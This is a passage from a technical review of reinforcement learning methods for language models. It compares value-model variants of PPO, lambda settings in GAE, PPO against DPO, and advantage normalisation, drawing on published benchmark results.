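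The value model normally has the same problem during training. With $\lambda = 0.95$ and a long response, its training target consists almost entirely of its own predictions for the next few dozen tokens. Wrong predictions near the start are therefore adjusted towards later predictions that are also wrong, and the real outcome takes many updates to influence them.

Yuan and colleagues trace the default of 0.95 to simulated robots and Atari games. Rewards there arrive throughout an episode and their total varies a great deal, so it makes sense to accept some bias to reduce noise. Language-model reasoning differs because the response gets a single reward at the end.

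### Pretraining the value model and separating the two λ

VC-PPO, short for Value-Calibrated PPO, corrects the value model's initialization by pretraining it before PPO begins. The frozen policy generates responses, and the value model learns to predict their final rewards with $\lambda = 1$. Its loss first fell quickly, as its predictions moved into the right range, and then more slowly. Yuan and colleagues believe that in the slower phase it learned which tokens were promising. After 100 steps of PPO, the policy scored 20.6% on AIME with 50 steps of value pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. The researchers suspect that the longest pretraining run overfitted.

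VC-PPO also uses two values of $\lambda$. The value model trains with $\lambda = 1$, so its target at every token is the final reward. The policy's advantages still use a $\lambda$ of about 0.95.

| Method | AIME, 8k context | AIME, 16k context |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6% | not reported |
| GRPO | 35.8% | 38.9% |
| VC-PPO without separate λ | 29.4% | not reported |
| VC-PPO | 41.9% | 48.8% |

At the same context length, the repairs raised PPO's score by 36.3 points and put it 6.1 points ahead of GRPO. Yuan and colleagues' main reported result is a larger rise, from 5.6 to 49.0, but the runs that scored 49.0 used twice the context length.

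The policy did best with $\lambda$ slightly below 1. With the value model's $\lambda$ fixed at 1, the AIME score was 34.3% with a policy $\lambda$ of 0.9, 41.3% with 0.95, 41.9% with 0.99 and 29.4% with 1. Yuan and colleagues conclude that noisy targets harm the value model less than noisy advantages harm the policy. The ablation with a single $\lambda$ for both also scored 29.4%, which suggests that it set $\lambda$ to 1. If so, it measures the effect of noise in the policy's advantages, not of the fading reward.

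They also argue that the policy can use any value function, however it was trained, without adding bias. This is true of the prediction GAE subtracts as a baseline, but when the policy's $\lambda$ is below 1, the advantage also includes later predictions. Bai and colleagues' formula shows that errors in these later predictions still bias the update. Separate values of $\lambda$ help by reducing those errors.

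### Matching λ to the length of the response

A fixed $\lambda$ treats a response of 200 tokens and one of 10,000 alike. In GAE the weights on later residuals add up to roughly $1/(1-\lambda)$, which is 20 for $\lambda = 0.95$, so each advantage depends mainly on the next few dozen tokens. *VAPO*, published by ByteDance a month after VC-PPO, makes this sum proportional to the response length $l$:

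$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda} = \alpha l, \quad \text{so} \quad \lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, the setting VAPO used, $\lambda$ is 0.95 for a 400-token response, 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. The value model still trains with $\lambda = 1$.

VAPO combined this rule with both repairs from VC-PPO and four other changes. Qwen2.5-32B trained with VAPO reached 60% on AIME 2024, and three repeated runs peaked between 60% and 61%. Yue and colleagues then removed one change at a time.

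| Change removed | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Value pretraining | 11% |
| Separate λ for policy and value model | 33% |
| Length-adaptive λ | 45% |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 46% |
| Equal weight for every token in the loss | 53% |
| Extra training to imitate correct responses | 54% |
| Sixteen responses per prompt instead of one | 55% |

Removing value pretraining brought back the collapse seen in ordinary PPO, which scored 5%. The three largest effects come from changes to the value model or to $\lambda$, so most of PPO's earlier failure came from how people had set it up.

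VAPO also beat DAPO, which has no value model and scored 50%. That gap is weaker evidence for value models, because VAPO had extra training on correct responses and DAPO did not. Without that training, VAPO still scored 54%.

### The case for dropping the value model

These results left open whether a value model was worth having. According to Kazemnejad and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter value model and its optimiser need 112 GB of memory, about as much as the policy and its optimiser. The value model's estimates also have to track a policy that changes after every batch, and PPO can collapse if they lag behind. GRPO avoids both problems. It uses the average reward over a group of responses, which is a usable estimate of the prompt's difficulty from the first step, without pretraining. DeepSeek had used GRPO to reach 47% on AIME 2024, starting from the same Qwen model on which ordinary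 PPO scored 5%.

*VAPO* acknowledges that a group average gives a stable baseline where a reliable value model is hard to train. It argues for training one anyway because a good value model can locate subtle errors, gives less noisy estimates for each token, and applies what it learns from one response to others. Kazemnejad and colleagues' ranking test shows how far an actual value model can fall short of that ideal. But their VinePPO experiments showed that accurate values help, so their results are evidence against poor value models rather than against value models in general.

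AsyPPO uses critics much smaller than the policy, which reduces the memory needed. GenAC's critic writes out its reasoning before it predicts a value, which is meant to improve the prediction but takes more computation each time.

### Why agents brought it back

An agent solves a task over many turns, alternating between writing text and using tools, and some attempts take far longer than others. If training waits for a full batch, many processors sit idle until the slowest attempt finishes. Asynchronous training avoids this by training on attempts as they finish while the policy continues to generate new ones.

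GRPO fits this arrangement badly because it cannot compute an advantage until every response in a group is complete. If seven of eight responses are finished, the policy keeps changing while the last one is generated, and the finished seven become out of date. GRPO also cannot form a group when a task can be attempted only once, as in a conversation with a real user. A value model allows training on a single response per prompt.

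Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, built such a method, called SAO, and published it in July 2026. Each prompt gets one rollout, which goes into training as soon as it is finished. Everything then depends on the value model, and SAO changes its training in four ways:

- It pretrains the value model on much more data than before.
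- It updates the value model twice for each update of the policy.
- It freezes the value model's attention layers, which had been producing very large gradients, and trains the rest.
- It skips text returned by tools when computing advantages.

The last change deals with a break in the sequence. After the policy writes a command, a tool adds text that the policy did not choose. Ordinary GAE would compare the prediction at the end of the command with the prediction at the start of the tool's reply. SAO links the end of one action to the start of the next:

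$$\delta = r + \gamma V(\text{first token of next action}) - V(\text{last token of this action})$$

The tool's reply still affects the second prediction, because the value model reads it, but the reply's own tokens receive no credit.

### Dropping tokens that are out of date

In asynchronous training, the program may update the policy several times while one rollout is in progress. Different tokens in the same response can therefore come from different versions. Storing every version to compute PPO's usual ratio would be impractical. SAO instead records each token's probability when the policy writes it and compares that with the current probability:

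$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{rollout}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

SAO drops a token from the update if its ratio falls outside a fixed range, which was 0.7 to 6 for mathematics and 0.2 to 4 for programming. If a token with a positive advantage has fallen in probability from 0.10 to 0.06, PPO's clipping keeps it. SAO drops it under the mathematics range, because a ratio of 0.6 suggests that the policy has moved too far for the old sample to be a reliable guide. A rise from 0.10 to 0.50 gives a ratio of 5, which is still within the mathematics range.

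Hou and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, to solve competition problems using Python. GRPO used eight responses to each of 16 prompts per batch, and SAO used one response to each of 128 prompts.

| Training | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | HMMT 2025 | IMOAnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 80.4% | 53.3% | 75.2% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 84.2% | 54.8% | 76.0% | 55.8% |
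| GRPO with SAO's masking rule | 93.5% | 70.8% | 84.0% | 70.0% |
| SAO | 97.3% | 74.8% | 88.3% | 74.0% |

Most of SAO's improvement over GRPO comes from the masking rule, which is separate from the value model. Masking added 8 to 16 points, largely because plain GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps while the masked version kept learning. Replacing groups with single rollouts and a value model added about four more points on each test. SAO and masked GRPO performed about equally for roughly the first 400 steps, then SAO moved ahead. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, the model solved 23.0% before this training, 27.0% after training with masked GRPO and 29.8% after training with SAO.

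Single-rollout training needed a good value model. When Hou and colleagues replaced it with the average of the last eight rewards for the same prompt, the model scored 79.8% on AIME 2025, slightly below its score before reinforcement learning. Updating the value model once per batch instead of twice gave 95.0%, and training all of its layers gave 90.6%.

They also tested whether to assign credit per turn or per token. In two variants, the value model produced one value for each of the agent's turns, and every token in a turn shared the same advantage. After 400 steps, these variants scored 85.8% and 87.3% on AIME 2025, against 89.8% with a separate advantage for each token. The gap was wider on BeyondAIME, at 60.5% and 62.8% against 66.8%. These results favour token-level credit when an agent's turns are long, but the turn-level variants also gave the value model less detailed training or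 averaged its predictions, which may account for some of the gap.

In a simulation of online learning, a judge rewarded one writing style and then switched to another. SAO recovered faster after each switch than a method that used the average of the last 128 rewards, because that average still reflected the previous preference.

SAO was also part of the agent training for GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active per token. This shows that training with a value model can work at that scale. Hou and colleagues did not publish a comparison with GRPO on GLM-5.2, so their evidence that SAO is better comes from the 30-billion-parameter model.

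### Keeping predictions within the possible range

SAO changed several things at once in agent training. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, August 2026) examined the value model more closely. Its method, BPCO, uses one response per prompt, as SAO does.

Qi and colleagues developed their method on a deliberately easy task. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems it could already solve, so a sound method should have brought the training reward close to 100%. Ordinary PPO collapsed even with $\lambda = 1$. A different clipping rule stabilised training, but lowering $\lambda$ to 0.99 made it unstable again. They kept this setting as a stress test because a $\lambda$ below 1 exposes the policy to the value model's errors.

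One source of error was easy to remove. A value model usually ends in a layer that can return any number, but if rewards lie between 0 and 1, so must the expected reward. Their value model nevertheless made predictions outside that range. Suppose it predicts 1.4 for a response that turns out to be correct. With $\lambda = 1$ the advantage is $1 - 1.4 = -0.4$, so PPO discourages a correct response. BPCO passes the raw output $z$ through a function that keeps the prediction within the reward range:

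$$V = R_{\min} + (R_{\max} - R_{\min})\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arctan z}{\pi}\right)$$

With rewards of 0 and 1, a raw output of 0 becomes 0.5, 1 becomes 0.75, and 10 becomes about 0.97. This mapping let the training reward approach 1 in the stress test.

BPCO trains the value model on final outcomes, as VC-PPO does. When Qi and colleagues instead trained it with $\lambda = 0.99$, its explained variance rose almost to 1, but the policy's training stayed unstable. The targets contained the value model's own earlier predictions, so they were easy to match, and matching them was weak evidence that the model could predict outcomes. High explained variance can therefore be misleading, because the value model may be predicting only how hard each problem is or reproducing its own earlier predictions.

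The method also leaves the policy's advantages unnormalised and uses VAPO's formula for $\lambda$, with a much larger $\alpha$. Qi and colleagues note that this formula makes the final reward's weight at the first token roughly $e^{-1/\alpha}$, regardless of response length. The table applies the formula to a response of 1,000 tokens.

| Setting | α | λ | Final reward's direct weight at the first token |
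|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed default | none | 0.95 | effectively zero |
| VAPO | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.0000002% |
| BPCO | 0.4 | 0.9975 | 8% |
| SAO | 1.5 | 0.9993 | 51% |

VAPO used a longer stretch of text to calculate each advantage, but the advantages of the earliest tokens still depended almost entirely on the value model. In the two methods from 2026, the real outcome has much more influence on the advantages, so errors in the value model do less harm.

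### A critic that sees the answer

The value model is needed only during training, so it can use information that the policy doesn't have. One version of BPCO gives it the reference answer along with the problem and the unfinished response. This doesn't change the correct prediction, because the problem already determines the answer, but it makes the prediction easier. If the reference answer is 17, the value model can identify a solution heading for 19 as wrong without solving the problem.

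On the small set of problems, showing the value model the answer made the training reward rise faster and increased explained variance. Accuracy on AIME 2025 also rose faster at first, but it peaked earlier and then declined, a sign of overfitting. On a larger set of about 40,300 problems, showing it the answer improved both training and AIME accuracy. Official solutions also helped a little, although only 7,300 of the problems had them. In a separate task, a judge scored open-ended responses against a list of criteria. Showing the value model the criteria improved its explained variance but not the policy.

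Qi and colleagues compared BPCO with a version of GRPO that samples 16 responses per prompt and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Both methods used the same clipping rule and the same total number of responses, so the comparison isolates the effect of how they compute advantages. BPCO did better with the 1.5-billion-parameter model on the larger set of problems, and with Qwen3-30B-A3B. The two methods did about equally well with the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which had not been through the later stages of training. On the open-ended task, BPCO learned faster, but GRPO eventually caught up.

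They also ran a value model with separate values of $\lambda$ and the length-adaptive rule, but with unbounded predictions and normalised advantages. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, this older recipe stopped improving on AIME after 100 steps. However, the comparison with GRPO counts only responses and leaves out the memory and computation that the value model needs.

### Starting without a trained critic

Hou and colleagues found that large-scale pretraining of the value model was essential, but they did not release the model or disclose how they made it. In October 2026, Bai and colleagues at the Chinese retailer JD.com published a study of what happens without this pretraining. Their reproduction, LiSAO, initialises the value model with the policy's parameters and trains it for only ten steps before policy training begins. Their improved method, Li²SAO, starts with groups of responses and later switches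 to single responses.

The experiments used 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, trained for 500 steps on two kinds of task. In one, the model wrote a complete solution in a single response, and in the other it could call Python while solving the problem. The scores are averages over AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026.

| Method | Single response, step 100 | Single response, step 500 | With Python, step 100 | With Python, step 500 |
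|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.1% | 63.6% | 51.4% | 61.8% |
| LiSAO | 25.2% | 61.9% | 45.4% | 63.2% |
| Li²SAO | 42.5% | 67.0% | 52.2% | 64.6% |

LiSAO was well behind GRPO at step 100 on both tasks. By step 500 it had almost caught up on single responses and was slightly ahead with Python. When the policy began to learn, the value model's explained variance was about −3 on single responses and −5 with Python, much worse than predicting the average every time. Explained variance took another 20 to 30 steps to reach zero, and the advantages were mostly noise until then.

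That doesn't explain everything, because on single responses LiSAO's training accuracy fell behind GRPO's only after about step 50, when explained variance was already positive. Bai and colleagues conclude that token-level credit adds little in this setting because one reward at the end gives little information about the tokens inside a solution, and a group average is already a good baseline. Tool use gives the value model clearer points at which to separate a good plan from a later mistake.

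This conclusion conflicts with two other results on single responses. VC-PPO beat GRPO by 6.1 points at equal context length, and BPCO matched or beat its group baseline. Both trained the value model more carefully, VC-PPO with 100 steps of pretraining and BPCO with bounded predictions. LiSAO's positive explained variance also doesn't show that its value model could distinguish good steps from bad ones, since its predictions may have mainly reflected which problems were easy. Bai and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that a poorly prepared value model performs worse than a group average, but weaker evidence that token-level credit helps little on single responses.

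Their own remedy, Li²SAO, supports this reading. It starts with eight responses per prompt and trains the policy with GRPO's advantages, while the value model learns to predict each response's reward minus the group's average, so estimating the problem's difficulty doesn't improve its predictions. An extra loss pushes the value model's prediction at the end of a correct response above its prediction at the end of a wrong one. Once the value model passes two accuracy tests for ten steps in a row, or at step 150 at the latest, training switches to one response per prompt and ordinary GAE. The switch came at step 142 on single responses and step 137 with Python.

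Li²SAO scored 3.4 points higher than GRPO on single responses and 2.8 points higher with Python. On SWE-bench Verified, with two 30-billion-parameter models, it solved 27.2% and 54.2% of the issues, compared with 24.6% and 52.8% for GRPO. The second gap is only seven issues out of 500. LiSAO also solved more issues than GRPO on this test, four more with one model and two more with the other.

The value model did not slow training. On the same eight processors, GRPO took 51.5 hours for 500 steps on single responses, or 36.4 hours with more of the processors assigned to generating text. LiSAO took 31.8 hours and Li²SAO took 28.9, because neither had to wait for the slowest of eight long responses.

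## The 2024 comparison of PPO with DPO and its test of three settings

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) blamed PPO's poor results on ordinary training settings, a year before Yuan and colleagues traced PPO's collapse on long solutions to the value model. They began by asking why the best results on academic benchmarks often came from DPO when the makers of ChatGPT and Claude relied on reward models and PPO. Rafailov and colleagues had reported that on a sentiment task DPO earned more reward than PPO at the same KL divergence, even when PPO could use the true reward.

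Xu and colleagues argued that DPO has its own weakness, and that PPO does better with advantage normalisation, a large batch, and a reference model that is slowly updated towards the policy.

### A theorem about unseen responses

The theorem implies that DPO is exposed to the same problem as PPO, even though DPO has no reward model for the policy to exploit. Every policy that PPO can reach by perfectly optimising a reward model fitted to the preference pairs also minimises the DPO loss, but PPO cannot reach some of the policies that minimise the DPO loss.

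The first half follows from the derivation of DPO, which applies the reward model's loss to the rewards that a policy implies. If the reward model fits the preference pairs as well as possible, the best policy for that reward model does too.

For the second half, Xu and colleagues give a counterexample with three possible responses. The data contain a single comparison, in which someone preferred $y_1$ to $y_2$, so $y_3$ has not been compared with anything.

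| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives $y_1$ probability $a$ and $y_2$ probability $b$, the DPO loss is

$$\log\big(1 + (b/a)^\beta\big)$$

This reaches its minimum whenever $b = 0$ and $a$ is positive. The loss is the same whether the probability taken from $y_2$ goes to the preferred response or to the unknown one. PPO's best policy gives $y_3$ zero probability, because it multiplies the reference model's probability, which is zero for $y_3$, by $\exp(R/\beta)$.

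The counterexample depends heavily on the reference model giving $y_3$ zero probability. A language model normally gives every response at least a tiny probability. Suppose the reference model gives $y_3$ a probability of 0.01 and splits the rest equally. The reward model was not trained on $y_3$, so its score for $y_3$ could be anything. With $\beta = 0.1$, a score 0.61 above that of $y_1$ is enough to make PPO's best policy prefer $y_3$ by nine to one as well. In general, if the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability and the reward model can represent any reward, the first half of the proof also works in reverse, and PPO and DPO have the same possible solutions.

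The more useful difference is that during training PPO samples responses that are missing from the data, while DPO does not. The KL penalty in PPO then lowers the reward for those that are unlikely under the reference model. Xu and colleagues tested this with small networks, eight prompts and eight responses. Both DPO and the reward model overrated some responses that were missing from the data. DPO raised the probability of one of them from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept such responses rare.

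Later work strengthened the case against DPO. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that DPO can fail when the preference pairs cover only some of the possible responses, even if its implied reward is accurate on those responses. According to *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025), full coverage isn't enough either. In its example, DPO has unlimited data on three responses and can still lower the expected reward, depending on how often each pair appears. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) found that, in a language model, the combined probability of the preferred and rejected responses fell during training, so the probability of other responses must have risen. It attributes this to both the DPO loss and the fixed dataset.

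### Dialogue and safety

For dialogue, Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, a set of 170,000 human comparisons of chatbot responses, and scored the results with a reward model not used in training. For safety, they used SafeRLHF, whose labels cover both helpfulness and harm. They preferred the more helpful response if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. The iterative DPO in the table repeatedly generates new responses and labels them with a learned reward model. The helpfulness scores are relative to Beaver, a model released with the safety data.

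| Training | Dialogue score | Helpfulness, SafeRLHF | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.532 | −2.12 | 52.1% |
| DPO | 0.611 | −2.86 | 95.8% |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | −2.96 | 99.9% |
| PPO | 0.718 | +1.69 | 99.5% |

Judges saw a smaller difference between PPO and DPO on dialogue than the scores suggest. GPT-4 compared their responses to 100 prompts and preferred PPO's 42 times and DPO's 30 times, with 28 ties. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. Human raters favoured PPO by 45 to 29, but agreed with GPT-4 only 60% of the time. Against iterative DPO, PPO's lead among human raters was smaller, at 38 to 33.

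The safety comparison has a different problem, because the two methods used different sets of pairs. The DPO result comes from a dataset that excluded pairs in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe. An appendix gives PPO's results with the same filtering. Its helpfulness was −8.04 and 94.9% of its responses were safe, both worse than DPO. The reward model had learned only about safety, and the policy often refused to answer, which is always safe.

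Starting from the same model and using the full dataset, PPO produced 99.6% safe responses with a helpfulness of 4.47, compared with 71.8% and −1.62 for DPO. PPO handled noisy pairs much better, but its results also depended on what a reward model could learn from the pairs.

### Programming problems

The programming experiments needed no learned reward because programs can be tested. PPO received a reward of 10 if a program passed every test and 0 otherwise. The first benchmark was APPS, which has three levels of difficulty. Each cell below gives the share of introductory, interview and competition problems that a Code Llama model solved within five attempts.

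| Training | 7B | 13B | 34B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 30.0 / 7.8 / 2.8% | 33.7 / 8.7 / 3.6% | 38.6 / 10.1 / 3.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 20.9 / 3.4 / 1.3% | 33.0 / 8.0 / 2.8% | 34.2 / 9.3 / 3.7% |
| PPO | 29.4 / 7.6 / 2.4% | 36.4 / 11.5 / 4.6% | 44.4 / 18.0 / 9.1% |

Iterative DPO lowered every score. PPO helped larger models more, and it made the 7-billion-parameter model slightly worse. The paper's summary that PPO can surpass other methods "in all cases" is therefore too strong.

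On CodeContests, which is harder, the model writes 1,000 programs for each problem, runs them on the public tests, and submits ten to the hidden ones. The 34-billion-parameter model solved 22.4% of the test problems after PPO, 15.2% after supervised fine-tuning alone, 3.2% after iterative DPO and 0% after DPO. The previous best system, AlphaCode, had 41 billion parameters and solved 16.4%.

DPO scored zero because the run broke down. After one pass through the data, the model was writing meaningless fragments of code. This shows that DPO can fail badly, but not how far a working version would trail PPO. The DPO run trained on pairs of programs from the dataset, which may have been quite unlike the model's own. On APPS, DPO solved 0.24% of problems when it started from a 13-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained, and 12.8% when it started from the fine-tuned version. PPO solved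 13.8% and 15.1% from the same two starting points.

PPO also received more training, making 16 passes over the programming problems and generating new programs each time, while DPO made only one pass because its performance was already deteriorating. Xu and colleagues tuned DPO's batch size and selected PPO's checkpoints on validation data. They don't report repeating runs with different random seeds or giving both methods the same number of samples, so the results compare two training recipes and only indirectly compare the algorithms.

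### Adding the settings one at a time

To find out what made PPO work, they started with a baseline that used batches of 64 and added the three settings one at a time, so each column of the table keeps the settings from the columns before it. The dialogue row again gives the reward-model score, and the APPS rows again allow five attempts.

| Test | Supervised fine-tuning | Baseline PPO, batch of 64 | Plus advantage normalisation | Plus large batch | Plus moving reference model |
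|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 0.532 | 0.706 | 0.716 | 0.716 | 0.718 |
| APPS introductory | 38.6% | 18.0% | 38.1% | 42.3% | 44.4% |
| APPS interview | 10.1% | 2.4% | 11.4% | 14.6% | 18.0% |
| APPS competition | 3.9% | 1.1% | 4.6% | 7.5% | 9.1% |
| CodeContests, 10 attempts | 0.9% | 4.3% | 6.8% | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| CodeContests, 100 attempts | 4.3% | 6.0% | 9.4% | 12.8% | 13.7% |
| CodeContests, 1,000 attempts | 12.0% | 7.7% | 15.4% | 19.6% | 21.4% |

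The three settings made little difference on dialogue, where baseline PPO already scored higher than iterative DPO and adding all three raised its score by only 0.012. On APPS, PPO beat iterative DPO only with the added settings. Baseline PPO solved 18.0% of the introductory problems, while iterative DPO solved 34.2%.

The results of Xu and colleagues suggest that normalisation brought the most significant benefit, although they write that the large batch did, especially on code. Normalisation added 20.1 points on introductory APPS problems, compared with 4.2 for the large batch and 2.1 for the moving reference model. The large batch did not add more than normalisation on any test, though the two tied on CodeContests with 100 attempts.

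The claim makes more sense when the results are compared with the fine-tuned model's scores. Baseline PPO had made that model much worse on APPS, and most of the gain from normalisation only recovered the lost performance, bringing the introductory score back to 38.1%, just below the original 38.6%. The large batch was the first setting to raise scores at all three levels clearly above the fine-tuned model's.

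Even so, the table can't show each setting's separate effect. Xu and colleagues added the settings in one fixed order and tested four of the eight possible combinations, so nobody knows how a large batch performs without normalisation. A large batch alone might also have recovered much of the lost performance, in which case normalisation would have looked minor if added second. A larger batch also means fewer rounds of training for the same number of passes through the data. However, in a separate test on APPS with a 13-billion-parameter model, scores rose with batch size at every level of difficulty.

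The CodeContests figures in this table probably come from the validation problems. The fine-tuned model solves 12.0% of problems here when any of 1,000 programs may count, but 15.2% on the test set when it can submit only ten. The second figure could not be higher if both covered the same problems. Xu and colleagues also used validation scores to select PPO's checkpoints, so the table may slightly overstate PPO's performance.

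These experiments do not test step rewards. Xu and colleagues changed code that could reward every token so that it gave one score per response. They also set $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ to 1, so the score counted in full at every token. They limited programs to 1,024 tokens, far shorter than the solutions on which PPO later collapsed.

Later papers repeated the advice more often than the evidence for it. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025), for example, lists the three settings as tricks that PPO requires.

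### A smaller gap in a more even comparison

Ivison and colleagues made a more even comparison the same year in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They started from one fine-tuned model and varied the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the training prompts separately. PPO again did better than DPO, but by at most 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general domains. Better preference data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%, so for those skills the data mattered more than the algorithm.

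*OpenRLHF* (2024), which describes a training framework, reports a similarly small difference. Its PPO model beat the fine-tuned model in 63.5% of comparisons, and its DPO model in 60.1%. Each figure has a standard error of 3.8 points, so the two are indistinguishable.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, offer a theory of when each method should perform better. With unlimited data, a separate reward model helps if it can represent the true reward but the policy cannot represent the best possible behaviour. DPO does better if the reward model is the weaker of the two. If both are good enough, the methods perform equally well.

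With limited data the theory favours the reward model, which has a simpler job. It only has to judge complete responses, whereas a DPO policy also has to learn how each token affects everything that may follow. In one constructed task, the reward depends on $k$ of $d$ features, and the error after $n$ comparisons is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{k \log d}{n} \text{ for the reward model and } \frac{d}{n} \text{ for DPO}$$

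With 50 relevant features out of 10,000, and ignoring constants, the numerators are about 460 and 10,000. Real preferences may not be so simple.

Shi and colleagues cite Xu's programming results as support, because test cases are a nearly perfect reward. They attribute DPO's early win over PPO to the weak reward model that Rafailov and colleagues used. That can't be the whole explanation, since DPO also beat PPO with the true reward. Poor PPO settings may also have contributed.

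### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Part of DPO's disadvantage comes from training on old responses. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on mathematics and varied how often the model writing the training responses was updated to the current policy. A verifier labelled the response pairs in every case. Accuracy on 500 MATH problems was 53.7% when the original model wrote all the responses, 58.7% when the current policy always wrote them, and 58.9% when the model writing them was updated only every 100 steps. GRPO reached 58.1%, so fairly recent responses were enough to close DPO's gap with it.

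New responses may not be the only reason that iterative DPO does better. In controlled experiments, *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) found that the separate preference model was a key factor. An offline method that transfers such a model's knowledge to the policy performed about as well as iterative DPO and took about 42% less training time.

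In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) report the most direct test of PPO for reasoning with a verifier. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tuned the batch size, minibatch size and learning rate for each method. PPO averaged 52.5% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 48.8% for iterative DPO. But rejection sampling, which has no value model, reached 52.3%, and GRPO reached 56.3%. PPO's lead over DPO therefore doesn't show that its value model or token-level credit helped.

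Rankings can also change with the task and model size. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with the same code and data. At 1.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO beat DPO by 8.9 points on GSM8K, which also supplied the training problems. On MATH, all five methods tested scored within 0.54 points of one another. At 0.5 billion parameters, DPO was slightly ahead of GRPO even on GSM8K. The main comparison did not include PPO.

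*Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) used HH-RLHF, the same dialogue data as Xu and colleagues. It trained Qwen2.5-7B with three random seeds per method, and GPT-5.2 compared the responses with those of the fine-tuned model. The table gives win rates on HH-RLHF, and on the instruction-following test AlpacaEval after training on another preference dataset, UltraFeedback.

| Method | HH-RLHF | AlpacaEval |
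|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.3% ± 0.5 | 69.1% |
| Online DPO | 81.7% ± 1.8 | 68.9% |
| PPO | 80.9% ± 3.0 | 72.5% |
| GRPO | 81.6% ± 1.9 | 74.2% |

DPO did best of these four on dialogue, and PPO beat it on instruction following. The ranking on dialogue depends on the judge, though. A separate reward model gave PPO an average score of 7.8 and DPO 6.6, the same order that Xu and colleagues had found with a reward model. PPO's win rate also varied about six times as much between seeds as DPO's. Its standard deviation was three points, so a single PPO run can easily score above or below DPO, and Xu and colleagues had no repeated runs on dialogue to rule that out.

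## Advantage normalisation

In the 2024 ablation on programming problems, advantage normalisation recovered most of the accuracy that baseline PPO had lost. Two years later, Qi and colleagues improved their method, BPCO, by removing it. The usual formula replaces each advantage with

$$\tilde{A} = \frac{\hat{A} - \text{mean}(\hat{A})}{\text{std}(\hat{A})}$$

so the new advantages average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. Programs usually add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

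### One name for several methods

The formula doesn't specify which advantages go into the mean and the standard deviation. Qi and colleagues note that many PPO implementations pool the whole batch. Others pool each minibatch separately, and GRPO pools only the responses to one prompt. An implementation can also combine these choices. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's account of its first reasoning model, describes subtracting the average reward of each prompt's responses and then normalising the results over a minibatch.

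Suppose a batch holds eight responses to each of two problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. The policy gets seven right on the easier problem and four on the harder one.

| Method | Easier problem, right | Easier problem, wrong | Harder problem, right | Harder problem, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the group mean only | +0.13 | −0.88 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
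| Then divide by the group's standard deviation | +0.38 | −2.65 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Then divide by the batch's standard deviation instead | +0.29 | −2.06 | +1.18 | −1.18 |
| Subtract the batch mean, divide by the batch's standard deviation | +0.67 | −1.48 | +0.67 | −1.48 |

Dividing by the batch's standard deviation multiplies every advantage by the same number, so the two problems keep their relative weight. Dividing by each group's own standard deviation multiplies the easier problem's advantages by 3.0 and the harder one's by 2.0. In the last row, the program does not distinguish between the problems, so a right answer gets the same advantage on both.

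The normalised advantages also depend on whether the program averages over tokens or, as Mistral did, over responses. Suppose a failed response has 900 tokens with an advantage of −1 each, and a successful one has 100 tokens with +1 each. The average over responses is 0, but the average over tokens is −0.8. Subtracting the token average changes the advantage of each token to −0.2 in the failed response and +1.8 in the successful one.

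Normalisation is meaningless over very small sets. With only two advantages in a minibatch, the larger always becomes +1 and the smaller −1, whatever their original values. AlpacaFarm, a 2023 paper on simulating human feedback, reports that normalising over small minibatches made PPO unstable.

### What subtracting the mean does

If three tokens have raw advantages of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6, the mean is 0.4, and centring changes them to −0.3, +0.1 and +0.2. The first token did slightly better than the value model predicted, but PPO now makes it less likely. Qi and colleagues argue that such reversals hamper exploration.

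The reversal does less harm on average than it seems to. Subtracting one constant from every advantage, like subtracting any other baseline, does not change the expected update at the first update of a round. Computing the constant from the same batch introduces a small error, which shrinks as the batch grows. Centring can also help when the value model is poor. If its estimates are too low by the same amount for every response, all the advantages are too high, and subtracting their mean removes the shared error.

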